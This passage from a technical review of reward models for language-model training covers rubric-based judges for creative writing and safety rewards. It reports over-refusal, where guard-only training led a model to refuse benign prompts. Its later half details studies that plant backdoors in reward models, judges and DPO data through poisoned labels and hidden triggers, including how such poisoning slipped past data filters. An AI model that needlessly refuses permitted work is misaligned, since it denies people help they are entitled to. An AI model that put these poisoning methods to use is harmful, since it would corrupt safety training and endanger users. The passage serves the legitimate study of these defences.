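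Wang and colleagues attribute the last seven points to requirements in the prompts, such as word limits and elements that the story must include. Their measurements of the judge are consistent with this. After training on reasons, the judge found 37.2% of the human reasons on general prompts, up from 25.1%, but only 25.3% on creative writing, up from 23.9%. The judge may have become more careful about explicit requirements without learning much more about why people prefer one story to another.

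*EnGRICH* takes a similar approach but needs human critiques for only a fifth of its training pairs. A second model learns from these critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then checks the judge's critiques on the remaining pairs. The effect on writing was smaller. On the same creative-writing test, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with a judge trained on verdicts alone, and to 21.4% with the new method.

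### What a rubric can check

In the earlier story about the bear and the seal, a judge with a rubric can check the word count and details such as whether the bear gets home and whether the seal keeps the same name. It is much harder to check whether the narrator has a distinctive voice, the friendship develops surprisingly, or the sentences have a pleasing rhythm.

A rubric can mention these qualities without giving the judge a reliable way to measure them. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from *LitBench* and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. In one, a tyrannical queen won over her opponents with absurd politeness. A criterion that asked for a twist would reward one in every story, and readers would soon expect it. A rubric can catch grammatical errors and incoherence more easily, but these did not generally distinguish the losing stories.

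A model can also over-optimize a fixed rubric. When Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single criterion, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore introduced 13 criteria one at a time, 100 steps apart, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. When five are active, the fifth has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each.

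A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the reward by comparing every pair of stories in a group of eight on each active criterion. Human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The next table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately, measured by win rates against the starting model on FictionBench, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Reward | Win rate |
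|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once, scoring each story alone | 57.5% |
| Whole rubric at once, comparing pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, scoring each story alone | 55.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparing pairs | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs produced most of the improvement. The team chose the order of the criteria carefully, but the order mattered less than that might suggest, since three random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0%.

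The same method gave a different result on health questions, where scoring each answer alone worked almost as well as comparing pairs, with gains of 13.4% and 14.6% respectively over the starting model. Motwani and colleagues point out that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment it suggests, are easier to verify. A judge can check that without seeing another answer, but it seems to need a second story to decide whether a plot is clear or a voice is distinctive.

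### Sameness after training

A model can learn to write better individual stories while its stories become more alike. The reward for each story usually doesn't depend on how many similar stories the model has already written.

Motwani and colleagues measured the policy's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Training with the fixed rubric reduced entropy to 73% of its starting value, while adding criteria gradually kept it at 93%. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with the fixed rubric and fell to 7.5 with the gradual one. Some stories from the fixed-rubric model also contained stray non-English text.

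These metrics measure only wording, so they could miss a model that reuses the same plot in different words. The fixed rubric's reward also came from an LLM judge, so the figures do not show whether scalar reward models cause more sameness than LLM judges do.

To reward variety directly, the team added a bonus for stories whose internal representations differed from those of the rest of the group. The FictionBench win rate fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, while the score on another writing benchmark, which checks story craft and the use of required elements, rose slightly from 80.9 to 82.2.

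### Why scalar models persist in writing

Scalar models are still used in creative writing mainly because they take little compute and are readily available. *LitBench* shows that they can predict readers' choices as well as generative models when trained on enough relevant votes. However, they have not beaten generative models as training rewards in either of the human comparisons. *Rewarding Creativity* found a clear advantage for its generative model, and Writing-Zero's comparison was inconclusive when both policies started from a model that already wrote well.

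The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Fein and colleagues' reward models took between three hours and a day to train on one machine with eight GPUs. Motwani's method needs 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active, whereas a scalar model would need only eight scores.

A developer can download a scalar reward model instead of training one, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, whose creative-writing score rose afterwards. But a general-purpose model may judge poorly the kind of writing a developer cares about. One Skywork scalar model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 56.4% on the creative-writing test in *Writing-Zero*. The reward models released with *LitBench* are more specialised, but they reflect the preferences of one Reddit forum's users.

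A scalar model can still have influence after it is replaced in the training loop. Jia and colleagues used one scalar model to choose the pairs for training their generative model and another to score the final writing models.

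## Evidence on safety: which parts of harmlessness can be checked

A developer can write down much of what makes a reply harmful, but it is harder to write down what makes a story good. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI that used two policies, meaning written sets of rules rather than the model in training. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and the behaviour policy sets out how to respond to each kind. The model should answer some requests, refuse others with a brief apology, and give a "soft refusal" to the rest. For example, if a user asks for methods of self-harm, a soft refusal should acknowledge the user's distress but decline to provide the methods.

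With such rules, several questions about a reply have yes-or-no answers: whether the model should have refused, whether it did, and whether the reply contains forbidden material. How well the model treated a distressed user is a matter of degree, and people can misjudge it. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

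A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It can answer some of the yes-or-no questions more accurately than others. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms (100 is perfect). On one public test set, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored 90.2 at detecting refusals and 79.5 at detecting harmful responses.

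Harmlessness is hard to check partly because datasets follow different rules. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for cases where reasonable policies differ. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe gave an F1 score of 90.8 on a strict dataset and 68.3 on a permissive one. Counting them as safe gave 76.3 on the strict dataset and 80.7 on the permissive one. A classifier can therefore check a reply only against a particular policy that someone has chosen.

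### One borderline prompt under three rewards

The earlier request for help picking a door lock is borderline because the user may be a locked-out tenant or a burglar. Suppose the model in training writes four replies. Reply A refuses in one sentence. Reply B refuses and accuses the user of planning a burglary. Reply C suggests calling the landlord or a locksmith, then explains how to pick the lock. Reply D gives the same instructions without that suggestion and adds tips for getting in without waking anyone.

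The table shows invented but plausible results from three rewards.

| Reply | Scalar preference model | Refusal classifier | Rubric, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief refusal | −0.5 | Refused | 5 |
| B: refusal with an accusation | −2.0 | Refused | 3 |
| C: instructions and safer options | 2.5 | Answered | 10 |
| D: instructions and tips for burglars | 2.8 | Answered | 6 |

The scalar model here was trained on comparisons of helpfulness, so it scores D slightly higher for its extra detail. A model trained on the choices of cautious annotators might score A higher. Mu and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenAI's helpfulness-only reward model. On requests that called for refusal, its scores did not distinguish between perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and replies with forbidden content.

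The refusal classifier does not distinguish A from B, or C from D. Its results also cannot determine whether a refusal should be rewarded, because that depends on how the written policy treats lock-picking.

The rubric is written for a policy that allows general information about locks but forbids help with entering unnoticed. It gives 4 points for answering the permitted question, 3 for not helping a burglar, 2 for not accusing the user, and 1 for suggesting the landlord or a locksmith. C correctly ranks first. But D earns 4 + 2 = 6 points and A earns 3 + 2 = 5, so if a group contained only those two replies, training would encourage D, which helps burglars.

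A developer can fix this by giving safety much more weight or by letting a safety failure override everything else. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, adds scores for safety and helpfulness, mostly from an LLM judge, and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments that weighted safety and the refusal penalty nearly equally, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final version gives safety much more weight.

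### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Another design trains two scalar models and sets a limit on harm. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers compared the same pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

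The helpfulness choices train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness choices train a "cost model" that gives more harmful responses higher scores. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it:

P(response is harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost))

A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that the response is harmful. A cost of zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas zero has no meaning in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

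Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In effect, each response earns

reward − λ × cost

where λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The team also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training data. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the final model more helpful. Training with the raw output of a safety classifier instead of the cost model reduced harm much less. At least for this small model, it helped to learn which of two responses was more harmful, and not only which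 responses were safe.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally produce a very harmful response. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

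Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of responses from the starting model and the trained model, compare the two lists rank by rank, and require a minimum total improvement. A developer can give more weight to the most harmful ranks. But the constraint counts only the ranks where the trained model is safer, so it guarantees lower overall risk only if the other ranks get no worse.

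The team trained seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different weightings. Five of them produced safe responses to 94% to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The version that weighted all ranks equally reached 92%, and the one that focused on a single rank reached 88%.

The cost model used in training also made these judgments, so they may miss cases where the trained models exploit its errors. GPT-4o-mini instead compared the models on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The version that looked only at the most harmful responses beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, with the rest tied. The win rate varied by several points between training runs, so this is a small gain at best. That version also scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF.

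### Rules instead of harmlessness labels

Preference labels go out of date when a developer changes its safety policy. Written rules are easier to update, but the first methods based on them still used learned reward models. Mu and colleagues describe two from 2022. DeepMind's Sparrow trained a reward model to detect broken rules on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model compare responses under general guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful one, and trained the reward model on those comparisons.

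OpenAI's rule-based rewards skip the step of turning rules into preference data. A language model, the grader, answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticises the user or provides any of what the user asked for. The grader's probabilities then enter a simple sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × P(yes to question 1) + w₂ × P(yes to question 2) + …

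The helpfulness score comes from a scalar reward model. The weights w are fitted to synthetic replies whose correct order follows from the rules. For instance, a good refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above forbidden content. There are only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes. The team needed human labels for only 518 responses, and used these labels to refine the grader's instructions.

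The table shows how the largest models did when members of the research team judged their replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data or reward | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

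Training with rules avoided most of the over-refusal (refusing requests that the model should answer), but it left the model less safe than training on human preferences did. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no forbidden content in 96.0% of replies from the rule-trained model, against 99.8% for the model trained on human safety preferences. Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one score, which is 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the other. That score weights both kinds of failure equally, which would be wrong for a developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals.

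The method also depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader answered 44% of the questions correctly, and the largest answered 94%. Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals.

### Why training leads to needless refusals

A refusal is almost always safe, so a reward that measures only safety makes refusal the easiest way to score well. The Qwen team tested this by training Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts. One version earned 1 if the guard model judged its reasoning and response safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version used a hybrid reward:

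- An unsafe response received its score from a scalar helpfulness model or −10, whichever was lower.
- A refusal received its helpfulness score or −5, whichever was lower.
- Any other response received its helpfulness score unchanged.

The percentages below are for the model answering without extended reasoning. Two models other than the guard judged safety, so that the guard would not evaluate its own effects.

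| Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so a high refusal rate is not in itself a fault. But the guard-only model refused 96.6% of all prompts, or about 2,135, so it must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones even if it refused every harmful one.

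The hybrid reward penalised refusals even when the prompt was harmful. The model refused only 5.3% of prompts in a test where 90% were harmful, so it apparently learned to respond in some other way, perhaps by steering the user towards something safer. WildGuard judged 1.9% of the replies unsafe, but the larger Qwen model judged 13.5% unsafe.

The hybrid reward, like the length penalty in Rufus-Air, depends on where the zero point of the scores happens to fall. A safe but useless reply that scored −12 would rank below an unsafe reply that received −10.

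Preference data can cause the same problem. After OpenAI's first training run with human safety preferences, the model refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had supplied too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests, so the reward model never learned to score such refusals low. The 84.7% in the earlier table comes from a later run, after the team corrected the data.

Newer models still face this trade-off. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes safety training on harmless, borderline and harmful requests, with a judge that scores each type differently. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later distillation stage reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and increased compliance with harmless ones by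 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones than before reinforcement learning. Using a larger model as the safety teacher nearly halved needless refusals, but made the model somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests.

Reasoning before answering could help a model tell whether a risky-sounding request is harmless, but *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that training models to reason about a user's intent only partly reduces over-refusal. The usual method applies the final answer's reward to all the text, including the reasoning, which may discourage the model from reasoning long enough to find a request's innocent meaning. The paper instead trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with competing rewards, so that it can explore risky ideas in its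 reasoning and still give a safe answer. This model refuses less often than standard safety-trained models.

A judge does not necessarily prevent over-refusal either, as Liu and colleagues found with the policy that refused ordinary requests.

### Response modes in Nemotron 3 Super

In *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA assigns each safety-related training prompt a response mode before the model writes anything. The choice depends on the prompt's source information, its category of harm and several small classifiers that detect signs such as a risk of self-harm, the targeting of a demographic group or hidden malicious instructions. Depending on the mode, the reply should offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the rest. A partial answer would suit a user who asks both how a lock works and how to avoid waking the occupants.

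NVIDIA then generates short reasoning about why the request might be unsafe and what limits apply, followed by a response that fits the mode. This approach follows deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety rules. A moderation classifier removes responses it flags as unsafe, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

The framework therefore produces examples for the model to imitate, not a reward. If a classifier puts the lock-picking prompt in the refusal mode, the model will learn to refuse it even though no reward model made a mistake.

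Reinforcement learning adds two safety tasks, one to discourage needless refusals and one to train the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. To find difficult jailbreaks, NVIDIA repeatedly rewrote prompts to attack an early version of the model and kept those that often succeeded. A generative reward model also judges responses against written principles, some about safety. NVIDIA's main benchmark results for the finished model include no safety test, so they do not show how well this combination works.

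### Small changes to safety preference data

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for what drives the safety scores of scalar reward models. It studied models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

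For each of 16,384 features, the team compared its total activity on the preferred responses (h⁺) with that on the rejected ones (h⁻):

contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme contrasts. If a feature's totals are 30 and 10 and C is 20, its contrast is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 20), or about 0.33. GPT-4o rated how closely the features with the strongest contrasts related to safety, and the team kept 32 of them. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

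The team used these features to find the pairs with the strongest safety signal, swapped the preferred and rejected labels on a small share of them, and trained new reward models. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Labels swapped | Safety, targeted pairs | Chat, targeted pairs | Safety, random pairs | Chat, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
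| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Swapping the labels on about 500 well-chosen pairs lowered safety accuracy by nine points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged. Random swaps had little effect on safety accuracy. A simpler attack, which swapped the pairs with the largest difference in reward, also lowered chat accuracy. With 5% of pairs swapped, safety accuracy fell to 77.7 and chat accuracy to 57.5, so a developer who tested only chat would have noticed the damage.

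A developer who ran a safety benchmark would also have noticed the targeted attack. A backdoor that switches off refusals only when a trigger appears would be harder to find. Shi and colleagues did not train a policy with the altered reward models, so their results do not show how much a chatbot's behaviour would change.

The same features can help clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of pairs that least supported safety raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one.

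### How much safety training still needs a preference score

Safe RLHF and its 2026 extension learn both harm and helpfulness from preferences. OpenAI's rules and Qwen's hybrid reward use a grader or a guard model to judge harm, but keep a scalar model to measure helpfulness. The helpfulness score may be unnecessary for safety-related prompts, because needless refusals increased only slightly when Mu and colleagues removed it for those prompts and used only the rules.

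Some developers do not separate safety from other preferences. For the smaller model that preceded Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA mixed safety pairs into the data for a general generative reward model. On harmful prompts, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. On safe prompts, the preferred response answered the question and the rejected one refused needlessly. NVIDIA labeled each pair based on how it had generated the responses, so nobody had to compare them. Amazon went further with Rufus-Air and relied on a general-purpose public scalar model to discourage harmful answers.

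Current safety training therefore does not need a scalar preference model for clear violations, and Beam's judge and NVIDIA's generative reward model suggest that it does not need one for borderline requests either. It still needs a learned model to determine what counts as harmful or helpful.

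## Poisoning experiments on reward models, judges and verifiers

In the SAFER experiments, about 500 swapped labels damaged a reward model's safety judgments, but the team did not train a policy with the damaged model. Poisoned data affects users through a reward model only if the reward model learns the attacker's preference from the data and the policy then learns it from the reward model's scores. In experiments, the first step has been easy and the second much harder. Replacing the scalar reward model with a judge, a verifier or DPO still leaves an attacker something else to corrupt.

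### From corrupted labels to a corrupted reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured both steps in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They simulated a malicious annotator who contributes to HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that later supplied the prompts for Rufus-Air. The annotator adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and labels the more harmful response as better. If the attack works, the finished chatbot will refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

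The researchers poisoned different shares of the dataset's harmlessness section, trained reward models on the result and tested them on about 2,200 pairs. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model scored the safer response higher.

| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
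| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When the word was present, the reward model's accuracy was 28.2%, meaning it preferred the more harmful response in about 72% of pairs. That is almost as often as it preferred the safer response when the word was absent. A reward model that ignored harm would score about 50%. Poisoning half a percent of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to push accuracy below 50%. A 13-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable.

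Accuracy on inputs without the word stayed at about 74% even when a tenth of the data was poisoned, so a developer who ran an ordinary benchmark on the reward model would not have noticed a problem.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the secret word, and a clean reward model scored the answers.

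The word made the policies harmful only when the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the data, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Changing the policy therefore took about ten times as much poisoned data as pushing the reward model below 50%, or roughly 2,100 conversations instead of 212. The researchers think that much poisoning is probably impractical.

Running reinforcement learning over the data twice with 3% poisoning produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than 5% poisoning did. Limiting 3% poisoning to prompts about murder also produced a backdoor, which worked on that topic but had limited effect on others. The size of the policy made no difference.

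The policy is harder to corrupt because it writes its own responses during RLHF, and the attacker can influence only their scores. When a model learns by imitation, by contrast, an attacker can supply the exact text for it to copy. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some poisoning because it already has to tolerate disagreement between honest annotators.

Once the corruption did reach the policy, the models trained with reinforcement learning learned a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, while models that only imitated the poisoned data did not.

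The experiment also gave the attacker some advantages. It used the same prompts, including those with the secret word, to train both the reward model and the policy. If the word had been missing from the policy's prompts, the reward model would have scored every response normally, and training would not have reinforced the backdoor. The researchers also assumed that nobody checked the annotators' labels.

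### Why a wrong reward may have little effect

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically why some errors in a reward model barely affect the policy. A policy holds an internal score for each response, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In the simplest case they study,

rate of change of a response's logit = probability of the response × its advantage

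The advantage here is the reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a faulty reward model gives a harmful response an advantage of 2, the highest possible when rewards run from −1 to 1. The response's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 if the policy produces it 10% of the time, but at only 0.000002 if the policy produces it one time in a million.

They also prove a more general result. Take two reward functions that disagree only about a certain set of responses, and train the same starting policy with each. The two trained policies will stay within a distance ε of each other as long as

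starting probability of the set ≤ 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest disagreement between the two rewards, B limits the size of the numbers that represent each response, and T is the training time. The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. If B is 1, each extra unit of T divides the permitted starting probability by about 22,000.

The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and perfectly measured updates. It does not cover poisoning, but it suggests a reason for the gap that Rando and Tramèr found. If a policy rarely writes harmful responses, a corrupted reward model has few of them to reward. Suppose a training run includes 10,000 prompts with the trigger and the policy writes 16 responses to each. If one response in a thousand is harmful, the reward model can reward about 160 of them. If the rate is one in a million, there will probably be none.

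Rando and Tramèr used PPO, so their 5% threshold may not hold for GRPO. GRPO can strongly reinforce a single high-scoring response in a group, even a rare harmful one.

Errors can also be harmless when they affect only responses that training already discourages. If a bad response deserves −0.8 and the reward model gives it −0.4, training will still make it less likely as long as the average reward is above −0.4. Shang and colleagues used this idea to build accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it only weakly. A poisoned reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts is therefore not enough to predict what the policy will do.

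### Attacks that needed less data

Later attacks on preference data worked by poisoning a smaller share of it. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that steered models by poisoning between 1% and 5% of the data. One of them, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), used a few natural phrases as triggers instead of a rare word.

Their own attack has no fixed trigger. The backdoor activates when a violent request is made in an angry tone, so it could affect users who know nothing about it. The team poisoned 1% or 10% of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF and trained six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses were harmful.

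With 1% of the training data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 71.7% of violent requests in angry wording that it had not seen in training. With 10% poisoned, it did so for 85.6%. It also responded harmfully to 23.7% of ordinary prompts at 1% poisoning and 28.1% at 10%, so its safety training was weak to begin with. A model with 1% of the data poisoned using a fixed secret word instead still gave harmful responses to 47.8% of the angry requests. The angry tone may therefore account for only about 24 percentage points of the 71.7%.

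Dutta and colleagues repeated the attack with PPO and a separate reward model. The table shows Gemma-2B's harmful responses to new angry requests. Gemma-2B is the smaller of the two models they tested this way.

| Training method | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.7% | 76.0% |
| PPO with a reward model | 57.3% | 69.2% |

The reward model weakened the attack only slightly, and 1% poisoned data was enough for Dutta and colleagues, whereas Rando and Tramèr needed 5%. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had also found that a narrower attack needed less poisoned data. Dutta and colleagues also used different models and counted harmful responses instead of averaging a reward model's scores. The 5% threshold comes from one set-up, so developers cannot treat it as a safety margin.

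The team tested six defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the model responded harmfully to 75.8% of new angry requests. Three methods that look for suspicious text or training examples left the rate between 70.5% and 75.2%. Two others, one that alters the model's weights and one that monitors its output, left it at about 72% to 73%. Model merging, which averages the poisoned model's weights with those of another model, worked best but only reduced the rate to 53.2%.

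The team also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It did better when told what kind of emotion the attacker had used and how the wording might look odd, which a real developer would not usually know.

### Poisoning DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so corrupted pairs act directly on the policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip. For a simplified policy, flipping one label changes the training update by a fixed amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. This gives a minimum for reaching a particular target policy:

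number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the clean data would push a model away from the attacker's target, and β is the strength of DPO's drift penalty. If G is 50 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to flip at least 250 labels. G and this minimum are usually larger when the target differs more from what a model would learn from the clean data. The attacker can't reach some targets no matter how many labels they flip, because the existing pairs may not contain the right comparisons. A similar rule holds for a simple reward model, but it doesn't predict how much of the corruption a policy would then pick up.

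Experiments on DPO have given different results about how well poisoning attacks work. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in training data that also raised benchmark scores, which would give a developer a reason to use it. With imitation training and 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the attack worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. With DPO, it worked on at most 30% of triggered inputs, though they cite *PoisonBench* (2025) as earlier evidence that preference data can carry backdoors.

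The DPO models had learned to rank the attacker's response higher in the training pairs but often did not generate it. DPO trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another, but the preferred response can still be rare. For example, if two responses each start with a probability of 1 in 100,000, training might raise the preferred one to 1 in 10,000 and lower the other to 1 in a million. The preferred response is then 100 times as likely, but users will almost never see it.

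The much higher success rates in *GREAT* may be because Dutta and colleagues also put poisoned examples in the imitation training before DPO. Imitating those examples directly teaches the model to write harmful responses. The tasks and triggers also differed, and Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. DPO alone may be harder to poison than imitation training, but most recipes that use DPO begin with imitation training.

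Wu and colleagues also tested two data filters on their imitation data. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other flags examples that the model in training still predicts badly. When set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, the first filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. The second filter also caught few poisoned examples.

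The filters failed because the poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones. A filter that flagged examples the model predicted unusually well would have separated the two groups almost perfectly in this test. An attacker who expected such a filter could probably write less predictable examples.

### A downloaded checkpoint

The poisoning scenario that would matter most for public reward models is one in which an attacker publishes a poisoned checkpoint and an unsuspecting developer trains a policy with it. A brief search of research since 2025 found no experiment that tests this with a language model. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data, trained the reward model and trained the policy themselves, as did Dutta and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr published their poisoned reward models, so another team could now try training a policy with them.

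An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has more power over the reward model than a malicious annotator does. The attacker controls all its training data, not just a few percent, so the 5% threshold would not be an obstacle. The attacker can also test the backdoor before release.

But this attacker has less power over everything else, because the developer chooses the starting policy, the algorithm and the prompts. If the backdoor needs a secret word and the developer's prompts never include it, the policy cannot learn the backdoor from the rewards. To plant such a backdoor in Rufus-Air, an attacker would have had to corrupt both the Skywork checkpoint and the prompts in HH-RLHF. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a company's name or the angry tone in *GREAT*, would not need tampered prompts.

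The closest experiments come from outside language modelling. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies world models, which predict how an environment will respond to each action so that a policy can be trained in simulation. The researchers poisoned a world model, then took the role of a developer who didn't know about the poisoning. They discarded the model's reward component, trained a new one on clean data, and trained a new policy inside the world model without exposing the policy to the trigger.

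When the trigger later appeared in a simulated walking task, the policy's score fell from 961 to 42. With a clean world model, the score under the same trigger was 940. Replacing the reward component had not removed the backdoor. Developers who build reward models on a downloaded language model and replace only the output layer may face a similar risk.

The result does not directly apply to chatbots. The trigger never appeared in the policy's training, so the policy must have failed because it still relied on the poisoned network while running. A chatbot runs without its reward model, so a backdoor can survive only if the chatbot learns it during training.

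*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) argues that most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning assumed too much access to the victim's training, and presents a supply-chain attack that needs no private information about that training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists many attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning that corrupt rewards, actions or the environment. Researchers therefore know a good deal about corrupted rewards in general, but much less about corrupted reward models that other people download.

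### Poisoned judges

Judges that developers train for the task can learn backdoors as easily as scalar models can. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to score responses from 1 to 5. They also built a poor chatbot that always included the trigger in its responses, and measured how much the poisoned judge overrated it. The table shows the results with a rare word as the trigger and 10% of the judge's training data poisoned.

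| What the attacker controls | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Responses given the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the same chatbot about 1.6, so the high scores did not reflect its quality. An attacker with full control needed to poison only 1% of the data to raise the average score from 1.4 to 4.6. That result applies to someone who trains and publishes the judge, which is how Tong and colleagues represent a victim downloading poisoned weights. Attackers with less control, such as a malicious annotator, were less successful in the same tests.

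An LLM judge has no special training data to poison. An attacker would have to place text where the model's developer might collect it, and could not control how anyone scores it. The first row of the table is the nearest test of this. A rare word used as the trigger had a modest effect, and two subtler triggers, based on style and sentence structure, did not raise the score.

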